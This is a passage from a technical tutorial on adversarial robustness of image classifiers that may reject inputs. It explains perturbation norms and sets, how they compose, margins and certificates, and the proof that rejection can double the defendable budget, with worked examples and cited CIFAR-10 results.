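# Adversarial robustness with a rejection option: how margins and perturbation sets determine the budget that can be defended

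## What robustness means when a classifier may reject

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Deep neural networks are good at this, but someone who knows a network can often change the label by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to perturbations of a given size if none of them leads to a wrong label. This is hard to achieve. According to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, even the best networks trained on adversarial examples struggled to exceed 67 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

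A selective classifier answers either with a label or with "reject", written ⊥. When it rejects, the input goes to a fallback, such as a human operator. Because it can reject an altered input instead of labeling it correctly, it should withstand larger perturbations than a classifier that must always answer. We can say fairly exactly how much larger, but only after defining perturbation size and error exactly.

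### The size of a perturbation

Let x be a clean input, meaning one that no adversary has touched, and let x + δ be the input that the classifier receives. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each coordinate of x, and a norm turns that list into a single number. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come to:

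- ‖δ‖₁ = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5
- ‖δ‖∞ = 0.4

All three belong to one family, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit when p grows without bound.

The ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ norms of a perturbation stay close together with three coordinates, but they can differ widely on images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Researchers usually test with a limit of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, move by up to about 0.031. A perturbation that moves all of them by that much has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ₂ norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ₁ norm of about 96, so a claim of robustness "up to 0.5" is meaningless unless the norm is specified.

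The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that the adversary may put in place of x. When a norm sets the limit, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, write it as

U(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε},

which is a ball of radius ε around x. The radius ε is the adversary's budget. The clean input x always belongs to U(x), since an adversary can also leave an input alone.

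### Two points on a line

A small example shows what rejection changes. Inputs are numbers on a line, where all three norms reduce to ordinary distance. The only clean inputs are −1, whose correct label is "negative", and +1, whose correct label is "positive", and they occur equally often. The classifier h has its threshold at 0 and labels inputs below 0 negative and all others positive, so it makes no mistakes on clean inputs.

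Robust error is the share of clean inputs for which some allowed perturbation gets a wrong label. In symbols, with the probability running over clean inputs x and their correct labels y:

err_U(h) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

With a budget of 1.5, the perturbation set of −1 runs from −2.5 to 0.5, and that of +1 from −0.5 to 2.5. The adversary can push each point across the threshold, so the robust error is 100 per cent. Moving the threshold to −0.6 reduces it to 50 per cent, because the adversary can still push −1 across but not +1. No classifier that always answers can do better, since any input between −0.5 and 0.5 could have come from either clean point, and whichever label it gets is wrong for one of them.

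Suppose a selective classifier keeps the threshold at 0 but rejects every input closer to 0 than 0.75. It still labels both clean points correctly, because they lie at distance 1 from 0. An adversary with a budget of 1.5 can move −1 no further right than 0.5 and +1 no further left than −0.5. Both of those positions are inside the rejection zone, so no perturbed input gets a wrong label.

The definition above does not register this improvement, because ⊥ is not the correct label and every rejection therefore counts as an error. The selective classifier still scores 100 per cent. Robust error with rejection is the measure that fits:

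err_U^rej(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y, or h(z) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some z in U(x) ]

A clean input contributes to this error if the classifier mislabels or rejects it, or if the classifier accepts and mislabels some allowed perturbation of it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls this quantity robust risk with detection. For a classifier that never rejects, the two errors are equal.

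At a budget of 1.5, the result depends on how wide the rejection zone is:

| Reject inputs closer to 0 than | Clean points at −1 and +1 | Perturbed points at 0.5 and −0.5 | Robust error with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no zone) | correct | accepted with a wrong label | 100% |
| 0.3 | correct | accepted with a wrong label | 100% |
| 0.75 | correct | rejected | 0% |
| 1.2 | rejected | rejected | 100% |

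A zone that is too narrow lets the adversary jump over it, and one that is too wide swallows the clean points.

### Why only clean rejections count as errors

If rejection never counted as an error, even on clean inputs, the last row of the table would be 0 per cent, and so would the row for a classifier that rejects every input. Such a classifier never gives a wrong label, whatever the data or the budget, but it is useless. For this reason, Tramèr requires the right label on clean inputs.

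Rejecting a perturbed input is counted differently from rejecting a clean one because the alternative may be a wrong label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where abstaining is often much safer than acting on a wrong label. In the line example, an input at 0.2 can be reached from both clean points, so any label would be wrong for one of them, and only rejection avoids this. The classifier cannot tell whether 0.2 is a clean input or a perturbed one, so it applies the same rule in either case. Only the person who computes the error knows which inputs were clean.

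Letting a classifier reject perturbed inputs without penalty is a choice, and Chen and colleagues object that this includes inputs that are barely altered. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead assigns a loss c between 0 and 1/2 to every rejection, whether or not the input is clean, and a loss of 1 to a wrong label. At c = 0 the classifier can reject everything without loss, while at c = 1/2 or above, rejecting is no better than guessing between the two labels at random, which has an expected loss of 1/2. Under this convention the selective classifier with the 0.75 zone has a worst-case loss of c, because the adversary can push both points into the zone.

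Work on selective classification without an adversary usually measures coverage, the fraction of inputs the classifier labels, separately from accuracy on those inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) is a typical example. Under this approach, rejecting a clean input lowers coverage but does not count against accuracy. Applying the same approach to adversarial inputs is likely to give odd-looking results. In the line example, an adversary with a budget of 1.5 can reduce coverage to zero while the robust error with rejection is also zero.

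### Where the reject option comes from

Rejection is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with machines that read worn or badly printed characters, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), a classifier following such a rule estimates a probability for each label and rejects when the largest one falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate but increase the number of rejections.

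That rule is meant for ambiguous data, but each of the two clean points on the line has one certain label. Only an adversary would put an input in the rejection zone around 0. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), similarly separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which is for inputs unlike the training data, and places adversarial examples under novelty.

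Researchers began using rejection against adversarial examples because training alone was not solving the problem. Kato and colleagues argued that even a flexible model is hard to train against every possible adversarial example, and that it should abstain on the severe ones. Detection also looked easier than robust classification, but Tramèr showed that, ignoring computation, the advantage is at most a factor of two in the budget. How well a rejection rule works depends on its uncertainty score. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared a range of current training methods and found several that raise accuracy under attack but make the uncertainty score worse at ranking errors, so that the classifier fails to reject confident mistakes.

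### Margin, logit margin and certificate

The selective classifier on the line succeeded because both clean points lie well away from the threshold. The margin of a clean input is its distance to the nearest input with a wrong label:

m(x) = inf{ ‖δ‖ : h(x + δ) ≠ y }

*MMA Training* (2018) describes the margin as the length of the shortest successful perturbation. The definition uses an infimum (inf) rather than a minimum because the boundary itself may be labelled correctly, with the wrong inputs starting just beyond it. An input that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation has margin 0. Both points on the line have margin 1.

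For a classifier without rejection, the robust error at any budget ε is the share of clean inputs whose margin is no larger than ε, ties aside. Computing margins exactly is intractable for deep networks, so Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated them with an attack that searches for the closest adversarial example. They compared the share of test images that were correctly labelled and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same budget. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

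The margin is easily confused with the logit margin, which takes much less computation. A network computes a score, or logit, for each label and answers with the label that has the highest score. The logit margin is the highest score minus the second highest, so it is a difference between outputs, while the margin is a distance between inputs. Multiplying every score by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but leaves the threshold and the margin unchanged. Comparing logit margins across inputs can also mislead. Suppose that on the line the positive score minus the negative score is 10x to the right of 0 and x to the left. Then +1 has a logit margin of 10 and −1 has a logit margin of 1, though both have a margin of 1.

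Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, raise this point against training methods that use the logit margin as a stand-in for the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the rankings by the two margins correlated strongly in most of the robustly trained networks they tested, with coefficients of up to 0.86. The two exceptions were trained with MMA and with the method of Xu and colleagues, both of which are designed to enlarge the input margin itself. The logit margin can therefore serve as a quick warning of a fragile decision on a network where someone has checked the correlation, but it does not give a budget.

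A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated probability of failure, that the classifier's label is constant within a given radius of an input. A certificate of radius r gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, and an attack that changes the label at distance d gives an upper bound. The two bounds can differ because, as Tramèr points out, certification can fail even when the label is constant within the radius.

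A label can be constant around an input and still be wrong. Suppose the adversary moves −1 to 0.5. The classifier labels every input within 0.4 of 0.5 as positive, so a certificate of radius 0.4 is valid there even though the label is wrong. Both clean points have a certificate of radius 0.75, but 0.5 does not, because some inputs within that distance are across the threshold. The rejection zone in the example amounts to requiring this larger certificate, so the classifier gives a label only if it is constant within 0.75 of the input received.

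On the line, a margin of 1 was enough to withstand a perturbation of 1.5, which no classifier without a reject option could do for both points. The values 1.5 and 0.75 were arbitrary. For a given margin, how large a perturbation can a classifier withstand if it may reject?

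## Specifying the perturbation set and checking how it composes

The argument splits each perturbation into two steps. When the adversary moves −1 to 0.5, the halfway point is −0.25, which lies 0.75 from both ends. The classifier labels −0.25 negative and 0.5 positive. Both labels therefore occur within 0.75 of the received input, 0.5, so the classifier rejects it. The same argument works for any perturbation that has a halfway point, as every perturbation in a norm ball does. But repainting a single pixel has no half-sized version, and neither does sticking a patch on a photograph, so it is worth checking how a perturbation set composes before deriving a budget from it.

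### Two steps, half steps and the way back

Palumbo and colleagues define three operations on a perturbation set U:

- The composition U²(x) contains every z that the adversary can reach from x by two perturbations in succession, so z ∈ U(t) for some t ∈ U(x). U³ allows three.
- The inverse U⁻¹(z) contains every clean input from which z could have come, which means all x with z ∈ U(x).
- A root U^(1/2) is a perturbation set Λ with Λ² = U. A cube root U^(1/3) satisfies Λ³ = U.

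*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) also uses a step forward followed by a step back. Its set U⁻¹(U)(x) contains all clean inputs that share at least one perturbation with x. If one of them has a different label from x, a classifier that always answers must misclassify their shared perturbation for one of the two inputs, as it did at 0.2 on the line.

For ℓₚ balls with p ≥ 1, all of this reduces to arithmetic on the radius. Take a step of length at most a and then one of length at most b. By the triangle inequality, ‖δ₁ + δ₂‖ ≤ ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖, the end point is within a + b of x. Conversely, take any z within a + b of x and stop on the way at

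t = x + (a/(a + b))·(z − x).

If t is within a of x, and z is within b of t, then z is within a + b of x. The radii therefore add, so if U is the ball of radius ε, U² is the ball of radius 2ε. The ball is its own inverse because ‖z − x‖ = ‖x − z‖. Its k-th root is the ball of radius ε/k, since k steps of that radius compose to exactly one step of radius ε. For the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the square root has radius 4/255 and the cube root about 2.7/255.

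Pixel values in real images must stay between 0 and 1. The result above still holds when the ball is clipped to this range, because the stopping point t lies on the straight line from x to z. Each coordinate of t is between those of x and z, so it is also in range. For a pixel at 0.02 and a budget of 0.03, the clipped set runs from 0 to 0.05. Two such steps cover the range from 0 to 0.08, as does one clipped step of 0.06.

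Rounding is a slightly different case. Image files usually store whole multiples of 1/255, and a budget of 8 such units can be split into two equal whole-unit steps but not three. This rarely matters in practice, since the stopping point exists only in the proof and a network accepts values between the stored ones. A guarantee against all real-valued perturbations in the ball covers the storable ones too. The same reasoning often works for other awkward perturbation sets, because a guarantee proved for a larger, better-behaved set that contains the original also covers the original.

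### Convex sets scale like balls

Suppose the adversary has the same options at every input, so that U(x) = x + S for a fixed set S of perturbations. Then U²(x) = x + (S + S), where the Minkowski sum S + S is the set of all sums s + t of two members of S. For a ball, S + S equals 2S, the same shape at twice the size. For a closed set S, S + S = 2S exactly when S is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

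For any s in S, 2s = s + s, so 2S always lies inside S + S. If S is convex, the midpoint (s + t)/2 of any two members s and t belongs to S, so s + t belongs to 2S and the two sets are equal. Conversely, suppose S + S = 2S. Then S contains the midpoint of any two of its points, and hence also the quarter points, the eighths and so on. These come arbitrarily close to every point of the segment between the two, so S, being closed, contains the whole segment and is therefore convex. This direction can fail if S is not closed. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 whose denominators are powers of two include all their own midpoints but omit other numbers between any two of them.

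Sets that fail this test are easy to find. Suppose the adversary can choose, for each input in the plane, between an ℓ₁ perturbation of size up to 1 and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 0.6. S is then the union of a diamond and a square. It contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), so S + S contains (1.6, 0.6). Half of that is (0.8, 0.3), which is in neither ball because its ℓ₁ norm is 1.1 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.8. Two steps can therefore reach a point that a single step with both budgets doubled cannot.

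A root need not be a half-sized copy of S. The whole numbers from −2 to 2 are not convex, yet {−1, 0, 1} added to itself gives exactly that set. The union of diamond and square, however, has no root of the form x + T. The convex hull of a set A, written conv(A), is the smallest convex set containing A. *The convexification effect of Minkowski summation* (Fradelizi, Madiman and colleagues, 2017) gives the identity conv(A + B) = conv(A) + conv(B). If T + T = S, then conv(T) is half of conv(S), and T has to include the corners of its own hull. The hull of S is an octagon whose corners include (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). T would then contain (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), and S would contain their sum, (0.8, 0.3), which it does not.

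The same check works for any closed and bounded S. If the midpoint of two corners of the convex hull of S lies outside S, then S has no root of this form. The union of an ℓ₁ ball and an ℓ∞ ball fails this check in every dimension of two or more, unless one ball contains the other.

A rejection rule can work even when S has no root, because it only needs a halfway point for each perturbation in S. Half-sized steps provide these points. Since 2S always lies inside S + S, two such steps reach everything in S and possibly more. This overshoot undermines the converse, Tramèr's argument that rejection gains at most a factor of two, because that argument requires two half steps never to leave S.

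With more and smaller steps, the adversary fills in the rest of the hull. Fradelizi and colleagues describe the classical result that k steps from S/k approach conv(S) as k grows, with the remaining gap shrinking at least as fast as 1/k in a fixed dimension. Adding a different kind of noise fills the gaps less reliably. *Finite convexification by Minkowski summation* (Meyer, 2026) studies when A + λK becomes convex for a large enough multiple λ of a convex set K. It never becomes convex if A is two points in the plane and K is a disc. If the boundary of K has no straight parts, as with an ℓ₂ ball, A + λK can become convex for a full-dimensional A only if A already contains the entire boundary of its hull. The union of the diamond and square is missing the boundary point (0.8, 0.3), so no amount of added ℓ₂ noise makes it convex.

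### Pixels, one-sided changes and patches

Some realistic adversaries do not fit a norm ball, such as one that may repaint up to k pixels in any way. The number of changed pixels is still a distance, two such steps change at most 2k pixels, and the inverse of the perturbation set is the same set. But because k must be a whole number, the nine-pixel set has no square root in this family, although it has a three-pixel cube root. The ten-pixel set does have a square root, the five-pixel set.

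A one-pixel set has no root of the form x + T. The double of each perturbation in T belongs to T + T, so each perturbation can change only one pixel. If two members of T changed different pixels, their sum would change two. All members of T are therefore limited to the same pixel, and T + T cannot include changes to any other. The halving argument therefore gives no benefit against a one-pixel adversary.

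A distance is thus not enough, as the continuous case shows even more clearly. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) concerns ℓₚ budgets with p below 1, where the balls are not convex. With p = 1/2, we can measure a perturbation by the sum of the square roots of its coordinate changes, which satisfies the triangle inequality and is therefore a metric. On the line, two steps of size 1 in this metric cover a length of 2, but a single step of size 2 covers a length of 4, so doubling the radius is not equivalent to taking two steps.

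Montasser and colleagues write that U⁻¹(U) is the ball of twice the radius for any metric, which is exact only when midpoints exist. Their guarantee still holds, because U⁻¹(U) always lies inside that larger ball. Tramèr's construction of a rejecting classifier can fail, because he states it for an arbitrary metric but the proof uses a point within ε/2 of both ends. For example, if the clean points are −1 and +1, the threshold is 0, and distance is the square root of length, the classifier withstands every step of size below 1. The theorem would then give a rejecting classifier for steps of size up to almost 2. But a step of size √2 ≈ 1.41 turns −1 into +1, and no rejection rule can defend against that. The problem does not arise when distance is measured by a norm.

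One-sided changes fail in another way. A malware author can add harmless code to a program but can't freely remove the code that does the damage. If each feature can rise by up to ε and never fall, S is [0, ε] in every coordinate. S is convex, so U² is [0, 2ε] and the root is [0, ε/2]. But the inverse is [−ε, 0], so a step forward followed by a step back gives U⁻¹(U) = [−ε, ε] instead of [0, 2ε].

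Rejection then no longer gains a factor of two. On the line, an adversary who can only add up to 1.5 can move −1 to anywhere between −1 and 0.5, and +1 to anywhere between 1 and 2.5. These ranges do not overlap, so a threshold at 0.75 classifies both correctly without rejecting anything. At a budget of 2, the adversary can turn −1 into +1, which defeats the classifier with or without rejection, so rejection gains nothing here.

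With two features and perturbations that can only add to them, a rejection option can increase the budget that can be defended without limit. Let (1, 0) and (0, 1) be clean points with different labels. Adding 1 to the zero feature turns either point into (1, 1), so a classifier that always answers must misclassify one of them once the budget reaches 1. A classifier that accepts only the two clean points withstands any budget, because additions cannot turn either point into the other.

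Tramèr gives patches as an example of a case his reduction does not cover. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of contiguous pixels it changes, violates the triangle inequality. Two patches of 2 × 2 pixels in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 photograph cover eight pixels together, but the smallest square patch that covers both is the whole photograph, with 1,024 pixels. A set of single small patches, anywhere in the image, has no root of the form x + T for much the same reason as the one-pixel set, because changes in opposite corners do not add up to one patch.

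Fixing the patch's position restores the composition property, but the option to reject then brings no gain. Repainting the same region twice has the same effect as repainting it once, so U² = U. Two photographs therefore share either all their perturbations or none. If they share all of them, the adversary can turn one photograph into the other, and if they share none, a classifier has no need to reject.

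### Converting between norms

A guarantee for one perturbation set carries over to every set inside it, so converting between norms means fitting balls into one another. In d dimensions, for p < q,

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q)·‖δ‖_q.

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the conversion factor between ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ radii is √3072 ≈ 55.4. An ℓ₂ certificate therefore needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover the standard ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, while an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ₂ radius of only 0.031. Halving the budget before converting gives the same result as halving it afterward.

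Because so much gets lost in conversion, some researchers give a guarantee for several norms at once. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, treat the case where neither ball contains the other, which for ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ means ε∞ < ε₁ < d·ε∞. They ask what follows for the norms in between if a classifier's label is constant on both balls. For ℓ₂, the largest ball inside the union has radius

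√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)),

and the largest ball inside the convex hull has a radius of about √(ε₁·ε∞), exactly so when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number. The union's radius shrinks with the dimension, but the hull's does not. In the plane, with budgets of 1 and 0.6, the exact figures are close: 0.72 for the union and 0.83 for the hull. With Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 budgets, ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, they come to 0.037 and 0.125.

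A defender can claim the hull's radius only if the classifier is affine, because when both balls lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does everything between them. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are affine in pieces, and the hull's radius holds as long as both balls fit into one piece. Croce and Hein trained networks to have larger pieces around the training images. For the union of the three balls on CIFAR-10 (with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1), they proved a robust error of at most 64.6 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the best previous method they tested, but the clean error was 47 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) applies the hull result to whole networks, but only as a rule of thumb.

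### Union, convex hull or sum

"Robust to ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ perturbations" can refer to three different adversaries. The weakest chooses one of the two balls for each input, which gives the union S₁ ∪ S₂. A stronger one uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call this an affine adversary, and for two norm balls its options are exactly the convex hull of the union. The strongest uses both budgets in full, which gives the sum S₁ + S₂. In the plane example, (0.8, 0.3) is in the hull but not in the union, and (1.6, 0.6) is in the sum but not in the hull. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 followed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ₂ perturbations of up to 0.5 + 1.74 = 2.24, more than four times the ℓ₂ budget alone.

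For norm balls the three fit together in a simple formula. Composing the union with itself gives

(S₁ ∪ S₂) + (S₁ ∪ S₂) = 2S₁ ∪ 2S₂ ∪ (S₁ + S₂),

so an adversary who takes two steps from a union gets the sum for free. The hull and the sum are both convex, and their roots are simply their half-sized copies.

The difference between union and hull matters for some classifiers and not for others. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for ℓₚ attacks on a linear classifier, the affine adversary does no better than the union adversary, and their CIFAR-10 networks were about as robust to one as to the other. They also construct a task where a non-linear classifier can withstand the union of ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ perturbations but no classifier can withstand the affine adversary. When one of the two attacks is a small rotation or shift of the image instead of a norm-bounded change, mixing makes the adversary stronger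 even against some linear classifiers, so the mixed attack is worth testing even when relying on the linear result.

Published multi-norm results mostly concern the union. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, certified CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 1. The entries are percentages of test images, and all but the clean column are certified:

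| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| For ℓ₂ only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| For ℓ∞, then fine-tuned for both | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

A network certified in one norm can evidently have almost no certified robustness in another, and even the best union figure comes with a considerable loss of clean accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23 per cent on CIFAR-100, up from 15.86 per cent for the better of two earlier methods. These figures are not directly comparable with certified ones because they measure accuracy under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

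*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) certifies robustness by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. Laplace noise gave the best trade-off between accuracy and certified radius for ℓ₁, and Gaussian noise for ℓ∞. But changing the noise changes the smoothed classifier, so an ℓ₁ certificate for the Laplace version and an ℓ∞ certificate for the Gaussian version do not combine into a certificate for the union of the two perturbation sets.

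### A checklist

Four checks cover the conditions that the arguments about rejection rely on.

1. Does x belong to U(x)? If so, every perturbation in U is also in U². If some process alters every input, such as recompression, add x to the set by hand.
2. Is the set symmetric, so that z ∈ U(x) exactly when x ∈ U(z)? For U(x) = x + S, this means that S contains −s along with every s. A rejection rule looks backwards from the input it received, while robustness looks forwards from the clean one. With a one-sided set, correct labels throughout U(x) do not ensure that the classifier accepts x itself.
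3. Does the root exist? If S is closed and convex, S/2 is a root and S/3 a cube root, which the theorem of Palumbo and colleagues on learners that see the test inputs requires. To rule out a root for a bounded S, look for two corners of the hull whose midpoint lies outside S.
4. Do midpoints exist? Norms always provide them. For any other distance, check that two inputs at distance ε have a point within ε/2 of both. Counting pixels fails this for odd budgets, and the square-root distance fails it for every positive budget.

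If S has no root, replacing it with its convex hull gives a set that does, but this larger set can contain very different attacks. If S allows a change of up to 1 in a single pixel value, its hull is the ℓ₁ ball of radius 1, which includes tiny changes to every pixel at once.

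## From a margin to a budget: the factor of two and its proof

A classifier with margin m at a clean input can withstand perturbations of size up to 2m there if it may reject, provided every perturbation has a halfway point. Tramèr proves this in terms of budgets, showing that any classifier that withstands perturbations of size up to ε/2 can be turned into a selective classifier that withstands perturbations of size up to ε. He also proves the converse, so for norm balls rejection increases the budget by exactly a factor of two. Both proofs construct the new classifier from a finished one by changing only what happens at prediction time.

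### From a classifier to a selective classifier

Let h be a classifier that always answers and has robust error β at budget ε/2. The selective classifier g handles a received input z in three steps:

1. Compute h(z).
2. Search for an input within ε/2 of z that h labels differently.
3. Reject if there is one, and otherwise answer h(z).

The robust error with rejection of g at budget ε is then at most β. To see why, take a clean input x with label y, and suppose h outputs y everywhere within ε/2 of x, which holds for all but a share β of clean inputs.

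The selective classifier g labels x itself correctly, because the search around x covers only inputs that h labels y. Let the adversary move x to some z within ε. The halfway point t = (x + z)/2 is within ε/2 of both, so h(t) = y and the search around z in step 2 covers t. If h(z) is wrong, t is a nearby input with a different label, so g rejects z. If h(z) is right, g either answers y or rejects. Therefore g never accepts z with a wrong label, and it can fail only on clean inputs where h already failed.

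The proof assumes nothing about how h behaves around z. The classifier may be wrong at z and over most of the surrounding ball, as long as the search region contains a point it labels correctly.

### From a selective classifier back to a classifier

For the converse, let g be any selective classifier whose robust error with rejection is β at budget ε. Tramèr builds a classifier f that always answers. If g accepts the received input z, f copies g's label. If g rejects z, f looks for any input within ε/2 of z that g accepts and copies g's label for that input. If there is none, f picks a label at random.

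This classifier has a robust error of at most β at budget ε/2. Take a clean input x on which g succeeds, so that g labels x correctly and answers either y or ⊥ everywhere within ε of it. Suppose the adversary moves x to z, with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2. The search around z cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and g accepts it. Any accepted input z′ that the search finds satisfies

‖z′ − x‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

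so g labels it y, and f answers y. It doesn't matter which accepted input the search finds first.

Suppose the clean points are −1 and +1 on a line, ε is 1.5, and the selective classifier rejects every input less than 0.75 from 0. If the adversary moves +1 to 0.3, the selective classifier rejects 0.3, so f searches from −0.45 to 1.05. In that range, the selective classifier accepts only inputs from 0.75 upward and labels them all positive, so f outputs "positive".

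So if no classifier without rejection can reach a certain robust error at budget ε, no selective classifier can reach it at 2ε. Tramèr uses this to extend a known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to selective classifiers, but he gives their budget as ε/2, which seems to be a slip. On the line, every classifier without rejection has a robust error of at least 50 per cent at a budget of 1.5, so every selective classifier has at least that error at a budget of 3. At a budget of 0.75, a selective classifier can reach zero.

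### Codes that detect and codes that correct

Tramèr compares the second construction to minimum-distance decoding in coding theory. A code is a set of permitted messages, called codewords, and the distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose a sender repeats a single bit three times, so the codewords are 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver chooses the nearest codeword, which works only if at most one bit was flipped. The message 110 is one flip from 111 and two from 000, so if two flips are possible, it could have come from either, and the receiver can only report an error.

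Clean inputs correspond to codewords, perturbations to flipped bits, and rejection to an error report. A code that detects 2t errors has codewords more than 2t apart, so the balls of radius t around them do not overlap and the receiver can correct t errors. The classifier f corrects perturbations in the same way, using accepted inputs in place of codewords.

### How the rejection radius divides the budget

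A selective classifier built in this way does not reject every perturbed input. How far it keeps answering depends on the rejection radius r, and the exact ranges follow from the same kind of argument as above. Suppose h labels everything within m of a clean input x correctly, including inputs at distance exactly m, and let r be at most m. For a perturbation of size s that moves x to z, there are three cases:

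- If s ≤ m − r, the whole ball of radius r around z lies inside the ball of radius m around x. Every label there is correct, so the classifier accepts z and labels it correctly.
- If m − r < s ≤ m + r, the two balls still share a point. One such point lies on the segment from x to z, at distance m from x, or at z itself if z is closer than that. Its label is correct, so if the label is constant within r of z, that label must be correct too. The classifier therefore answers correctly or rejects.
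- If s > m + r, the balls do not meet. All the labels around z may be wrong in the same way, and there is no guarantee.

For a margin of 4/255 this gives:

| Rejection radius r | Accepted and correct up to m − r | Correct or rejected up to m + r |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |
| 4/255 | 0 (the clean input only) | 8/255 |

Each unit added to the rejection radius extends the outer range by one unit and shortens the inner range by one. The full factor of two comes at r = m, where the classifier may reject even the smallest perturbation.

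The rule also limits the rejection radius for a given budget, since r must be at least ε − m and at most m. On the line, with margin 1 and budget 1.5, r can be anything between 0.5 and 1, so a zone of 0.3 was too narrow, one of 1.2 was too wide, and 0.75 worked. If the margins are unknown and the aim is only to avoid wrong labels, the best choice is r = ε/2, because the classifier needs a margin of at least r and at least ε − r, and the required margin is smallest when these are equal.

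Keeping r slightly below m is safer, because an input at distance exactly m may have a wrong label. For example, the classifier on the line labels 0 positive, so with r = 1 it accepts +1 but rejects −1.

Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent result in different notation. They write the rejection radius as δε and the range in which rejection counts as an error as αε. The selective classifier's error is then at most the robust error of h at budget

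ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

A margin of ε′ is just large enough for both αε ≤ m − r and ε ≤ m + r to hold. The paper's theorem covers two classes and distances that come from a norm, but the three cases above work for any number of classes.

They also show that the bound is tight. To see why no cleverer rejection rule would help, let two clean inputs with different labels lie at distance D. Suppose a selective classifier answers correctly up to distance a from each and never accepts a wrong label up to distance b. If a + b were D or more, some point on the segment between the two inputs would be within a of the first and within b of the second. The classifier would have to give that point the first label, which is wrong for the second. So a + b must be less than D. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the two inputs has margin m = D/2, and the rule gives a + b = 2m = D, so apart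 from the tie at equality, no rule can do better.

The same trade-off holds for error-correcting codes. A receiver can correct up to t errors while detecting up to s, with s at least t, exactly when t + s is smaller than the distance between the closest codewords. The codewords 0000 and 1111 differ in four positions, so a receiver can either detect up to three errors and correct none, or correct one and detect two.

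### The same rule for general perturbation sets

Suppose the adversary's options are not a ball. Let V(x) be a set of inputs around the clean input x, including x itself, that h labels correctly. In place of a rejection radius, choose a perturbation set Λ, and let the selective classifier reject z unless h gives the same label to all of Λ⁻¹(z), the inputs from which Λ could have produced z. Palumbo and colleagues write the rejection rule in this form. For an adversary with perturbation set U, two conditions replace the inequalities on m and r:

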